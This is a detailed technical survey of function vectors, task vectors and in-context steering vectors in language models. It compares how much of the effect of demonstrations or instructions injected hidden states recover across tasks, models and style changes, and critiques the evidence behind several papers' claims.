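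Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors from prompts in a "Q:" and "A:" layout, then tested them in GPT-J with 20 other layouts, such as "input:" and "output:" or a plain arrow. With the vectors added, average accuracy was 40.0% on the bare query and 76.2% after shuffled demonstrations. Changing the punctuation and labels reduced the gain on the bare query by about a third, from 52 points to 34, though Todd and colleagues describe the results as similar to those in the original layout. Results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

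The vectors work about as well in ordinary sentences as in the original layout, and sometimes better. In "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gives the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% with it. The past-tense vector, which was weak on the bare query, reaches 49% in this sentence and 67% in a slightly longer one. The more lenient scoring of generated text, described earlier, may account for part of this. Wording still matters, as the past-tense vector reaches only 16% in "When I think of x, I usually".

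Later work shows that the vector also encodes the format of the original prompts. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) computed function vectors for single prompts and compared them. Vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by concept, with antonyms near antonyms, even across two languages, while vectors from multiple-choice prompts all fell into one group regardless of concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) shows that prompt format also affects the output. Vectors from French prompts push the model toward the French word for the answer, and vectors from multiple-choice prompts raise the probability of an opening bracket. Vectors from Spanish prompts push toward French almost as strongly as those from French prompts, so both seem to carry a general "foreign language" signal rather than one for a particular language.

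Some of the recovered accuracy on a bare query must then come from format, which the demonstrations supply too.

### Vectors from written instructions

A plain instruction can specify the same task as a set of demonstrations. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector procedure to instructions, using 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks and twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, to generate candidate instructions from demonstrations of each task, such as "Reverse the semantic meaning" for antonyms, and kept the five that worked best for the model being tested.

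The procedure also needs an uninformative prompt to score the heads against. An instruction has no outputs to shuffle, so the uninformative prompt is instead text of similar length and probability that doesn't describe the task: strings of tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. The choice among these barely changed which heads scored highest.

Injecting the resulting vector raised accuracy on the bare query from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 7.7% on the bare query and 85.1% with the instruction in the prompt, so an accuracy of 50% would be a net recovery of 55%. Todd and colleagues found about the same recovery for demonstrations in GPT-J, but they used different tasks and filtered their queries.

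Instruction vectors work much better in models with post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Davidson and colleagues tested the copies of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, that its developers released after each stage of this training. The vectors improved after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on human preferences, while the final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Vectors from post-trained models also helped the corresponding base models, which have no post-training, in three cases, but not in the two smaller Llama 3.2 models.

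Demonstrations and instructions rely on mostly different attention heads. Of the 20 strongest heads for each, seven are shared in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both vectors at once usually works better than adding either one alone, which is consistent with them carrying different information. But adding one of them twice does about as well in some models, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector.

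This study also shows that using a fixed injection layer can hurt performance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction vector did poorly at layer 11, a third of the way through the model. The best layer was 15 for the instruction vector and 8 for the demonstration vector.

### Newer models

Function vectors work in most newer models, with one clear exception. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that they work in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but that the researchers could not get them to induce tasks in Gemma 3. Copied hidden states do work in Gemma 3 in the same study, so the problem seems to be in building the vector from attention heads. It is not known why that fails in Gemma 3.

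*Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) repeats Todd and colleagues' basic finding, then turns to vectors improved by training. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Injecting the vector lowered average accuracy below the zero-shot level in at most 1% of cases. Tasks with higher zero-shot accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy with the vector, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.87. The paper concludes that function vectors redirect abilities the model already has and don't teach new ones.

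The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is weak support for it. The vector's effect is added to zero-shot accuracy, so accuracy with the vector would correlate with zero-shot accuracy even if every vector added the same number of points. The pattern is also missing from the older data on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks in LLaMA-13B, where the correlation is only about 0.2 and depends on a single task, copying the first item of a list. In that data, the vector raises accuracy at capitalizing letters from 0% to 94%. The model certainly had that ability already, since it scores 100% with demonstrations, but its zero-shot accuracy did not reflect it.

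Recovery can be low even when the answer is a single word. On the eight text-classification benchmarks that Kwon and colleagues used, where the answer is a label such as "positive", a function vector raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 63.5% to 66.8%. Demonstrations raised it to 82.7%, so the vector's net recovery was 17%. Three quarters of the vector's gain came from one benchmark, TREC, in which the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they require. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 69.7% to 71.3% with a function vector.

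*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that injecting a vector made Qwen3-8B substantially better at naming the emotion in a text in every language tested, even when the vector came from demonstrations in a different language. Scoring may explain much of the difference. In the emotion study, the model could answer with any word, and in two of the examples given for altered prompts, it answered "yellow" and "The man" without the vector but "fear" and "anger" with it. Part of the gain may therefore come from answering in the right format, which would not raise scores in Kwon and colleagues' study because they restricted answers to the permitted labels.

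Llama 2 70B, from 2023, appears to be the largest model for which these studies report a function vector's accuracy, at 83.8% on the bare query. The newest such models are in the Qwen3 family, from 2025, but the figures for Qwen3-8B are for classification, where recovery is low. The evidence for high recovery on word-to-word tasks in a large model therefore comes mainly from a single 2023 model, and how recovery changes in larger models is unknown.

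## Rules that depend on the kind of input or are spread over several labels

Most of the tasks in the previous section apply one rule, such as capitalizing a letter, to every query. A bijection task mixes a mapping with its inverse, so the model must also recognize which kind of input it has. After "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" the answer is "d", but if the query were "d", the answer would be "D". Each input still has only one correct answer, unlike in prompts that mix tasks so that several answers are acceptable.

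A vector from the last arrow recovers much less on bijection tasks. It also does badly when no single demonstration shows the rule, for example when the model has to infer the boundary between two classes from several labelled examples. Dong and colleagues explain these failures by arguing that one vector can't express such rules. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, argue that in categorization tasks the rule stays spread over the demonstrations and never gathers at the last arrow.

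### The vector as one blended demonstration

In a 2025 preprint, Dong and colleagues proposed the Linear Combination Conjecture: an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. They renamed it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" for ICLR 2026. The new abstract describes the single demonstration as distilled from the originals and no longer mentions a linear combination, but the mathematics below depends on the linear form.

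The derivation uses small transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. Each training problem has a hidden matrix W. The model receives pairs of vectors (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) with yᵢ = Wxᵢ and has to predict Wx for a new x. To imitate a text prompt, Dong and colleagues give each demonstration three positions, which hold x, a vector of zeros in place of the arrow, and y.

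They prove that the training objective has critical points, where the gradient is zero, at which the first layer does two things. It joins each x to its y, so that one position holds a whole demonstration. It also fills each arrow position with a weighted sum of all the demonstrations, which is, up to two scaling constants,

> z = (Xβ, Yβ)

The columns of X are the inputs, the columns of Y are the outputs, and β contains one weight per demonstration. With two demonstrations and equal weights, z contains the average input and the average output. Training may not end at a given critical point, but the models that Dong and colleagues trained did end up with weights of this form.

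The evidence from full-size language models is less direct. Dong and colleagues computed saliency, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. At layer 10, each output token draws mainly on its own demonstration. At layer 12, the last arrow draws on the outputs of all the demonstrations. The best layer for injecting the vector is the next one, layer 13. They also altered one demonstration at a time and found that later demonstrations affect the vector more, so β seems to give them more weight.

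### Why a single pair gives a map of rank one

The remaining layers of the linear transformer estimate W by a variant of gradient descent. One step of ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, gives (up to a constant)

> W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ = YXᵀ

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. The matrix y₁x₁ᵀ has rank one, because it turns any query q into (x₁ᵀq)y₁, which is always a multiple of y₁. A sum of n such matrices can have rank n, provided n isn't larger than the number of dimensions. After an injection, the prompt contains only the pair (Xβ, Yβ), so the estimate is

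> W′ = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

This has rank one, however many demonstrations went into the blend.

The ordinary estimate multiplies each demonstration's input by its output and then adds the results, whereas the injected one adds the inputs and outputs separately before multiplying. Suppose that, in case-flipping, lowercase is +1 and uppercase is −1. "a → A" contributes (−1)(+1) = −1 and "B → b" contributes (+1)(−1) = −1. The sum is −2, and multiplying a query by a negative number flips its case. Blending the two demonstrations equally instead makes both the input and the output 0, so their product is 0 and the information about case is lost. Some of it survives with unequal weights, so Dong and colleagues rely on a more general result.

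Suppose W has rank one and swaps two nonzero vectors, so that y = Wx and x = Wy.

1. Every output of W is a multiple of the same vector. Both x and y are outputs, so y = cx for some number c.
2. It follows that x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x.
3. Since x isn't zero, c² = 1, so either y = x or y = −x.

The matrix xxᵀ/‖x‖² copies x by sending it to itself, and its negative performs negation by swapping x and −x. Dong and colleagues conclude that an injected vector can handle copying and negation but no other bijection.

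### Two-way tasks in Llama-7B

They tested this in Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table shows percent accuracy. The one-way columns average the two directions of each pair, such as English to French and French to English, except for antonyms, which have a single one-way figure. The last column is half the one-way accuracy with the vector, which is what a model would score on an even mix of queries if it could do both mappings but chose the direction at random.

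| Pair | One-way, few-shot | One-way, vector | Two-way, few-shot | Two-way, vector | If direction is a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase–uppercase | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100 | 55 | 47.5 |
| English–French | 82.5 | 77.0 | 54 | 35 | 38.5 |
| English–Italian | 83.0 | 76.0 | 70 | 47 | 38.0 |
| English–Spanish | 90.5 | 81.5 | 64 | 43 | 40.8 |
| "go"–"going" | 99.5 | 96.0 | 80 | 41 | 48.0 |
| "go"–"went" | 98.5 | 93.5 | 52 | 33 | 46.8 |
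| "go"–"gone" | 88.0 | 73.5 | 55 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Singular–plural | 91.0 | 83.5 | 76 | 51 | 41.8 |
| Average of the above | 91.6 | 84.5 | 68.9 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Antonyms | 89 | 83 | 83 | 73 | 41.5 |
| Copying letters | – | – | 100 | 98 | – |

Llama-7B flips the case of every letter correctly with demonstrations, but only 55% with the vector. On mixed English and French, accuracy falls from 54% to 35%. It falls less on the two tasks that Dong and colleagues predicted would be exceptions, from 100% to 98% on copying and from 83% to 73% on antonyms. They report the layer with the highest accuracy, so a badly chosen layer can't explain the failures.

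Across the eight pairs that fail, the average accuracy with the vector equals the accuracy expected from guessing the direction. The match is this close partly by luck, because individual pairs range from 14 points below that expected accuracy to 9 points above it. Still, the pattern suggests that the vector enables both mappings without indicating which one a query needs.

### How far the test supports the theory

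Few-shot accuracy is low on several of these pairs. It averages 91.6% when the task runs one way and 68.9% when it runs both ways. If all the additional errors come from choosing the wrong direction, the model with demonstrations chooses correctly only about 75% of the time. On present and past tense, the few-shot score is 52%, barely above the 49% that guessing the direction would give, so a vector has almost nothing to recover. The best evidence therefore comes from the pairs on which demonstrations work well, letter case and "go"–"going", where accuracy falls from 80% to 41%.

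The failure is also smaller by other measures. Raw recovery over the eight pairs is 61%, compared with 92% for one-way mappings. In Llama-13B, net recovery relative to four demonstrations is 72% for the bijection class. This is the lowest of the five classes, but knowledge tasks are not much higher, at 79%.

A more serious problem is that the rank-one argument rules out tasks on which vectors succeed. If W′ has rank one, all its outputs are multiples of the same vector, Yβ, so it can't capitalize both "a" and "b" unless the vectors for "A" and "B" are parallel. Yet the injected vector gets 91% of capitalizations right. For copying, the proof shows that a rank-one matrix can map one particular x to itself, but copying all 26 letters requires a higher rank unless their vectors are all parallel. Taken literally, the theory predicts failure on nearly every task in the table, including the one-way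 tasks.

Dong and colleagues' own injection experiment with linear transformers doesn't expose this problem because it uses only rank-one matrices W, which make every right answer a multiple of a single vector. They also normalize the outputs, so the model only has to get the sign right.

Llama-7B presumably avoids the limit because its weights already link each letter to its capital, so the vector only needs to indicate which mapping to use. If so, bijections may fail because the vector doesn't indicate both mappings and the condition for choosing between them. This would still be a limit on what the vector conveys, but the proof about rank doesn't establish it.

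The antonym result also supports the theory only weakly. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case y = −x, which would require the vector for "sad" to be the negative of the vector for "happy". They do not measure this, and it is doubtful because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts ("I feel happy", "I feel sad") and tend to have similar vectors. Even if every adjective's vector were the exact negative of its antonym's, negating many independent pairs would again take a high-rank matrix.

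A simpler explanation for the two exceptions is that one instruction covers both halves of each task. "Give the opposite" applies equally to "happy" and "sad", and "repeat the input" applies to any letter, so the model doesn't need to detect the kind of input. But "flip the case" is also a single instruction, so this explanation works only if Llama-7B has no equally available operation for flipping case, which nobody has tested.

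Dong and colleagues acknowledge that linear attention and synthetic regression may not capture how real language models work. Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, make the simplification look somewhat more reasonable by finding that a vector's effect passes through the later layers largely linearly, despite the nonlinear operations there. But their finding concerns the path from the injected vector to the output. The rank-one argument requires a linear path from the query to the answer, and the one-way results in Llama-7B suggest that this path isn't linear.

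### Injecting at every arrow

The theory suggests a remedy. In the linear model, every arrow position acts as a further demonstration, so k different vectors give a sum of k rank-one matrices, which can have rank k. Dong and colleagues therefore inject vectors at all the arrows of a few-shot prompt:

1. Take a prompt with N demonstrations and a query, which has N + 1 arrows.
2. Generate N + 1 separate prompts for the same task, each with ten demonstrations.
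3. Save the hidden state at the last arrow of each of these prompts.
4. Replace the states at the N + 1 arrows of the first prompt with the saved ones, all at the same layer.

They compare this with injecting one vector at the last arrow of the same few-shot prompt.

| Model | Demonstrations in prompt | Tasks | No injection | Last arrow only | Every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 1 | Bijection | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
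| Llama-13B | 4 | Bijection | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Llama-13B | 4 | All | 81.5% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 4 | Bijection | 57.9% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 4 | All | 75.5% | 79.6% | 79.9% |

Replacing five states instead of one adds about two points on bijection tasks in Llama-13B and about one in Pythia-12B. Over all tasks, it adds 1.0 points in Llama-13B and 0.3 in Pythia-12B, and the Pythia-12B gain is smaller than the variation between repetitions. On translation in Llama-13B, however, injecting at every arrow is slightly worse than injecting at the last one when the prompt has one to three demonstrations.

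The method also uses many more demonstrations than the prompt contains. The five vectors used with a four-demonstration prompt are built from fifty other demonstrations, and the two used with a one-demonstration prompt are built from twenty. In the one-demonstration case, Llama-13B reaches 61.8% on bijection tasks, compared with 62.2% when it is given three ordinary demonstrations. Injection is therefore an inefficient use of examples, though it might still save computation if the experimenter reuses the vectors for many queries.

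Dong and colleagues think the gains are small because the last arrow dominates. They cite an experiment by Hendel and colleagues, who injected the vector for one task into a prompt demonstrating another and found that the model mostly performed the injected task. In a decoder-only model, the last arrow is also the only one that can attend to all the demonstrations, whereas the proofs assume that every position can attend to the whole prompt.

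This explanation is plausible, but it makes the experiment a weaker test of the rank argument. If the model makes little use of the vectors at earlier arrows, injecting more of them doesn't raise the rank of what it computes from them. If it does use them, five vectors should have raised accuracy on bijections by much more than two points. Even in the linear models, adding arrow positions doesn't improve accuracy, and Dong and colleagues suggest that the blends stored there serve as backup copies of the demonstrations.

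### Rules that no single demonstration shows

Zheng and colleagues divide tasks by how many demonstrations are needed to define the rule. In what they call a knowledge task, such as naming a country's capital, one demonstration is enough in principle, because the model already knows the capitals. In a categorization task, the demonstrations have to define the categories. Their main example uses random strings of one to ten characters, labelled 0 if they have fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. The demonstration "wkc → 0" fits many rules, and even several demonstrations may not show where the boundary is.

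The labels in such tasks can be arbitrary. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses prompts in which groups of invented words ending in "-om" go with "quil" and groups ending in "-ak" go with "zorp". A model can't have learned this rule in training, so it has to get it from the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues have since retitled their paper *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. The results below are from the 2024 version, which tested only LLaMA-7B. One demonstration raises the model's accuracy on capitals from 0% to 70%, and further demonstrations add little. Accuracy on string lengths rises gradually and passes 80% only with more than seven demonstrations.

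For capitals, injecting the state from the last arrow of a prompt with three or more demonstrations works about as well as the demonstrations themselves. Injection works best in the middle layers, where the accuracy of the ordinary few-shot run also rises most steeply. For string lengths, injection leaves accuracy near chance (50%).

### Copying the states at the labels

Zheng and colleagues used the saliency scores to work out where else to look. In layer 14, the last arrow draws most on the labels of the demonstrations, which are "Beijing" and "Tokyo" in the capitals task and zeros and ones in the string-length task. Later labels have higher scores in the capitals task, but there is no such trend in the string-length task, as one would expect if every example helps to locate the boundary.

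They therefore copied the hidden states at the labels from one prompt to another. The source is an ordinary few-shot prompt. The destination has the same number of demonstrations, but with different inputs and random labels, so it doesn't reveal the rule. At one layer, they replaced the state at each label in the destination with the state at the corresponding label in the source. The later title calls each of these copied states a local task vector.

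In the middle layers, this brought the model's accuracy on string lengths back up, and copying more of the labels helped more. Zheng and colleagues describe the best result as comparable to the ordinary few-shot run. Their results on a wider set of tasks are more modest. In the table, "single" means a vector from one prompt, "averaged" means the mean of vectors from several prompts, and all figures are percent accuracy.

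| Rule for answering 1 | Few-shot | Last arrow, single | Last arrow, averaged | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of a's and b's has more than 5 letters | 78 | 57 | 61 | 66 |
| String of mixed letters has more than 5 letters | 72 | 54 | 56 | 63 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64 | 55 | 62 | 60 |
| y ≥ x for a pair (x, y), 8 demonstrations | 57 | 50 | 51 | 53 |
| y ≥ x for a pair (x, y), 16 demonstrations | 71 | 55 | 56 | 61 |
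| Average | 68.4 | 54.2 | 57.2 | 60.6 |

If chance is 50%, these averages give a chance-adjusted recovery of 23% for a single vector at the last arrow, 39% for an averaged vector and 58% for the states at the labels. The label states do better than the single vector on every row. Zheng and colleagues write that the label states do best on all the tasks, but the averaged vector does better on the digit task. Few-shot accuracy is also low on some rows. With eight demonstrations of y ≥ x, the model is only seven points above chance, so a two-point difference between methods means very little.

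These numbers don't support the paper's strongest claim, that task vectors don't exist in such tasks. The vectors at the last arrow are weak, but an averaged one recovers more than a third of what the demonstrations add. It also beats the single vector on every row, probably for two reasons. An average over several prompts draws on more demonstrations, which matters when each one contributes only a little. Averaging also dilutes the effect of the source prompt's own query on the saved state. If that query was a long string, the state may already lean towards "1", which would be wrong for about half of new queries in a task with two labels.

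The label positions also matter in ordinary few-shot runs. When Zheng and colleagues reset the states at those positions during a run on string lengths, accuracy fell gradually, as if the model were losing one contribution at a time. Unlike the copying experiment, this tests whether the states are necessary.

Local task vectors are present in knowledge tasks too. For capitals, copying the label states improves accuracy, and the best layers for doing so are earlier than the best layers for copying the state at the last arrow. Zheng and colleagues infer that the information first collects at the labels and then converges on the last arrow. For string lengths, they found no sign of this convergence.

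Zheng and colleagues also investigated what the label states contain, since the rule can't be inferred from the zeros and ones alone. A string's length is easiest to read from these states in the first few layers, especially layer 2. Removing the directions that encode length badly reduced accuracy in early layers but had almost no effect around layer 13, where copying the label states works well. They conclude that by then the states contain an abstraction of the rule and no longer depend on a record of each string's length. That may be right, but the method removes only directions that a linear analysis connects with length, so length could remain in some other form.

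With eight demonstrations, copying the labels transfers eight vectors, while copying the last arrow transfers one. This is an important weakness in the comparison, because some of the labels' advantage may come from the number of vectors rather than their location.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Limited rank can't explain why the vector at the last arrow does poorly on string lengths. With two labels, one direction can represent "1" and its opposite can represent "0". A rank-one matrix can then multiply the direction for "1" by the string's length minus 5.5, which gives the right sign every time.

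Zheng and colleagues' explanation might well extend to bijections, though they don't test any. A prompt for case-flipping needs at least one demonstration in each direction, so its rule is also spread over several labels. To answer the query "D", a model could naturally rely on the demonstrations with uppercase inputs, such as "B → b". In an ordinary few-shot run, it can do this by attending to the relevant labels, but in a run with one injected vector it has no labels to attend to.

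Other work draws a similar line between selecting a known task and learning a new one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, by Yang, Cho and Inoue, separates learning which labels are possible from learning how inputs map to them. For capitals, the model needs only the first because it already knows the mapping. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves a limit that depends on the dimension of the space containing a model's task vectors, whereas Dong and colleagues' limit concerns the rank of the map that one vector produces. If the right predictions for new rules vary in more independent directions than this space has dimensions, states inside it are too close together to encode all those predictions accurately, so the model must represent new rules outside it.

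Several experiments could show whether the vector or its location is at fault.

To separate the effect of the vectors' location from the effect of their number, an experimenter could copy eight label states in one run and eight arrow states in another, with the same source and destination prompts. If the labels still do better, location matters. If the two do equally well, the number of vectors is the more likely reason for the labels' earlier advantage.

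One test would state the rule in words. A prompt with the instruction "flip the case of the letter" doesn't spread the rule over several labels. If a vector from the end of this prompt makes the model flip case in both directions, then one vector can express the rule, and the vector from demonstrations fails because the information doesn't reach the last arrow. Failure would be harder to interpret, because instruction vectors are unreliable even on simple tasks. A learned task vector that succeeded on case-flipping would also show that one vector is enough.

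Decoding the rule from the hidden state at the last arrow wouldn't show that this state can make the model apply the rule. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that a classifier can tell which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrates from hidden states throughout the prompt, but that only the states at certain tokens can induce the task in a new run.

Sorting the errors by direction is the easiest test, and it might reveal a third cause. Dong and colleagues report one accuracy for each two-way task, but the 55% on case-flipping could arise in at least two ways. The model might produce either case at random for each letter, or it might apply the same direction to every query that receives a given vector. To find out, one could extract some vectors from prompts that end in a lowercase query and others from prompts that end in an uppercase one. If the first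 group makes the model capitalize everything and the second makes it lowercase everything, the saved state already contained the direction for the source query. The vector would then fail on half of new queries because they need the opposite direction.

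## Changes of style and behavior

Each query in the tasks so far has one right answer or a few. A request to make an insult polite has many acceptable answers, which differ in how polite they are and how much of the original meaning they keep. Sheng Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou developed in-context vectors for such changes in *In-context Vectors* (2024). Because the target is a matter of degree, a vector can push the model further than the demonstrations do. The recovered share can then exceed 100%, though this sometimes makes the text worse.

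### How pairs of texts give a direction

The original procedure used five pairs of texts, such as a toxic sentence and its polite version. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, later wrote out the construction for pairs of prompts:

1. Run the model on the two texts of a pair separately, and save the hidden state at the last token after every layer.
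2. Join each text's states into one long list. For Llama 2 7B, that makes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
3. Subtract the negative text's list from the positive text's list, which gives a difference dᵢ for pair i.
4. Find the vector v of length one that maximizes the average of (v · dᵢ)² over all pairs.

The result is the first principal direction of the differences. Since the formula squares each product, v and −v are equally good solutions, but one of them makes the text more toxic. The software framework in *EasySteer* (2025) resolves this by projecting the examples onto v and flipping the sign of v if the negative examples score higher.

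The principal direction can also differ from the average difference. Suppose two pairs have differences (2, 3) and (2, −3), where the first number measures politeness and the second sentence length. Their average, (2, 0), is purely politeness. But the average squared projection is 4 along politeness and 9 along length, so step 4 returns the length direction. The same can happen with real pairs if they differ more in something irrelevant than in the target.

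Liu, Chen and colleagues justify adding a vector by looking at what a prompt does to attention. When a prompt precedes the query, a head's output at a query token becomes

> w · (output from the query alone) + (1 − w) · (output from the prompt alone)

The prompt shifts the output by an amount that depends on the attention weights, which differ from token to token, while an in-context vector shifts every token equally. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt asking for sycophancy causes large shifts at some tokens in Llama-3.2-3B and almost none at others. The vector therefore imitates the prompt only crudely, even when it produces the same behavior.

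### How strength affects the text

The experimenter adds v to the hidden states at every token, using the matching portion at each layer, and then restores the original length:

> h′ = (h + αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

The strength α controls how far the state turns toward v. If αv is at right angles to h and equally long, the component along h shrinks to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its original size. If αv is twice as long as h, only about 45% remains. Since h contains what the model has computed about the query, a larger α preserves less of that information.

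Without the rescaling, states can also grow beyond the lengths that later layers normally receive. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tests corrections for this on toxicity and emotion, including restoring the length. The corrections cut perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, from about 82 to 30 and reduced repetition to roughly a third.

### Detoxification and sentiment in Llama 2

In 2024, Brumley and colleagues tested in-context vectors on two rewriting tasks. For detoxification, they used 1,057 toxic sentences with polite rewrites by GPT-4. For sentiment, they used 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews that GPT-4 had shortened and then turned positive. They left out the word "Paraphrase:", which the original experiments put after each input, so that only the vector would suggest a rewrite.

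The researchers tried several injection strengths and numbers of demonstrations and kept the best vector for each task. Classifiers scored the behavior. The table also gives Dist-1, which measures word variety, and entropy, which falls as text becomes repetitive.

| Task and model | Measure | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification, Llama 2 7B | Safe outputs | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
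| | Dist-1 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 47.4 |
| | Entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B Chat | Positive outputs | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| | Dist-1 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 75.8 |
| | Entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

Function vectors made both behaviors worse. Brumley and colleagues suggest that a few attention heads aren't enough to carry such broad behaviors. They found that the 20 strongest heads had little effect on detoxification. In-context vectors produced large shifts but made the text much more repetitive.

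The 96.2% should be discounted further because Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs with an entropy above 2.0, and kept a vector's results if at least 60% of its outputs passed that filter. If only 60% passed and the rest counted as failures, the score would be 58%, which is lower than the score without a vector. The filter itself is sensible, because meaningless output can also be non-toxic. One steered output from Pythia-6.9B, for example, was only the label for an answer, repeated several times.

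These results come from demonstrations in a question-and-answer format. With plain pairs, as in the original method, the text was much more fluent but the shift was somewhat weaker. Brumley and colleagues did not run few-shot prompts on either task, so their figures measure the change from the baseline but not how much of the few-shot effect the vector recovers.

In one example, steering made a negative review positive but lost some of its content. The reviewer had called about a three-day car rental and complained that the company refused to match a price, quoted more than its website and had clueless staff. The steered model wrote, "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" The behavior score rises from 0 to 1 because the rewrite is positive. If content is scored by how many of four topics remain (the rental, its length, the price and the staff), the score drops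 from 100% to 50%, because the rewrite mentions only the price and the staff. "The staff found me a three-day car rental at a great price" would score 100% on both measures, but the sentiment classifier can't distinguish it from the steered output.

### Why the share can exceed 100%

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared vectors and demonstrations on a common scale. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain statements, some typical of a narcissist, for example. They varied the number of demonstrations N, up to 128, and the strength m of a steering vector, a general name for a direction that shifts behavior when added. Theirs was the average difference between last-token states on two contrasting sets of prompts. A simple formula fitted the odds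 of answering in character:

> log odds = b + a · m + γ · Nˢ

Here b, a, γ and s are fitted constants. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for data left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The influences of the vector and the demonstrations add up, so a vector at a given strength has the same effect as a certain number of demonstrations.

Suppose the log odds start at −4, which is a probability of 2%. If the demonstrations add 4, the probability rises to 50%. If a vector at strength 1 instead adds 5, the probability rises to 73%, and net recovery is (73 − 2) / (50 − 2), or 148%. At strength 0.8, the same vector would give 100%. Net recovery therefore depends on the strength the experimenter picks, but only within a range, because the formula broke down at large strengths. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

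When scaled to equal length, vectors from prompts with several demonstrations had a weaker effect than vectors from single queries. Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### Broad aims and exact wording

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared vectors with three-demonstration prompts on personality, sentiment and features of language such as redundancy. Each domain has targets at three levels: what to express, how to express it and which exact words to use. Examples for personality are expressing autonomy, presenting decisions as one's own and using the term "self-authored". Each demonstration is a pair of answers to the same question, one that fits the target and one that doesn't.

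The vector here is the average difference between the two kinds of answer. An OpenAI model scored each output from 0 to 4 on the target behavior, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which falls sharply if any one is low. The table gives net recovery on behavior alone and then on the combined score, calculated from averages over the three domains.

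| Model | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 121% / 99% | 97% / 82% | 1% / 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% / 83% | 77% / 73% | 2% / 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% / 73% | 76% / 74% | 4% / 3% |

For Gemma-2-9B and broad aims in personality, the behavior score is 0.45 without steering, 2.71 with demonstrations and 3.16 with the vector, so net recovery is 120%. But the combined score is 3.10 with either method, a recovery of 100%, which suggests that the extra autonomy made the rest of the answer somewhat worse. On language features, the same model's recovery exceeds 100% on both measures, at 169% for behavior and 131% for the combined score.

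The vectors almost never produce a required word, and Xu and colleagues found that increasing their strength often degraded the text without helping. Attention heads can copy the word from a prompt, but a vector made by averaging the differences between answers has to encode it along with everything else that distinguishes those answers. Vectors can also fail to reproduce a format. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), which modifies the stored attention keys and values instead of hidden states, two of the tested reasoning formats transferred poorly. Many answers opened with a word in square brackets, as the examples did, but lacked the structure that should follow.

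The denominators in the table probably include the effect of a written description as well as that of the demonstrations. In Gemma-2-9B, a prompt that only describes the target scores 2.57 on broad personality aims, close to the 2.71 with three demonstrations. If the three-demonstration prompts also contain that description, as seems likely, most of the gap that the vector closes comes from the instruction rather than the demonstrations.

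Xu and colleagues also tested a direction from principal component analysis, the technique originally used to compute in-context vectors. It scored lower than the average difference on broad aims in every domain and model, so that technique may not be the best way to use paired demonstrations.

### When demonstrations make the style worse

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write a scientific abstract in the style of a particular author, given three of that author's abstracts. A classifier then correctly identified the author for 31.0% of abstracts written without examples, 28.1% of those written with the examples in the prompt and 34.5% of those written with a steering vector.

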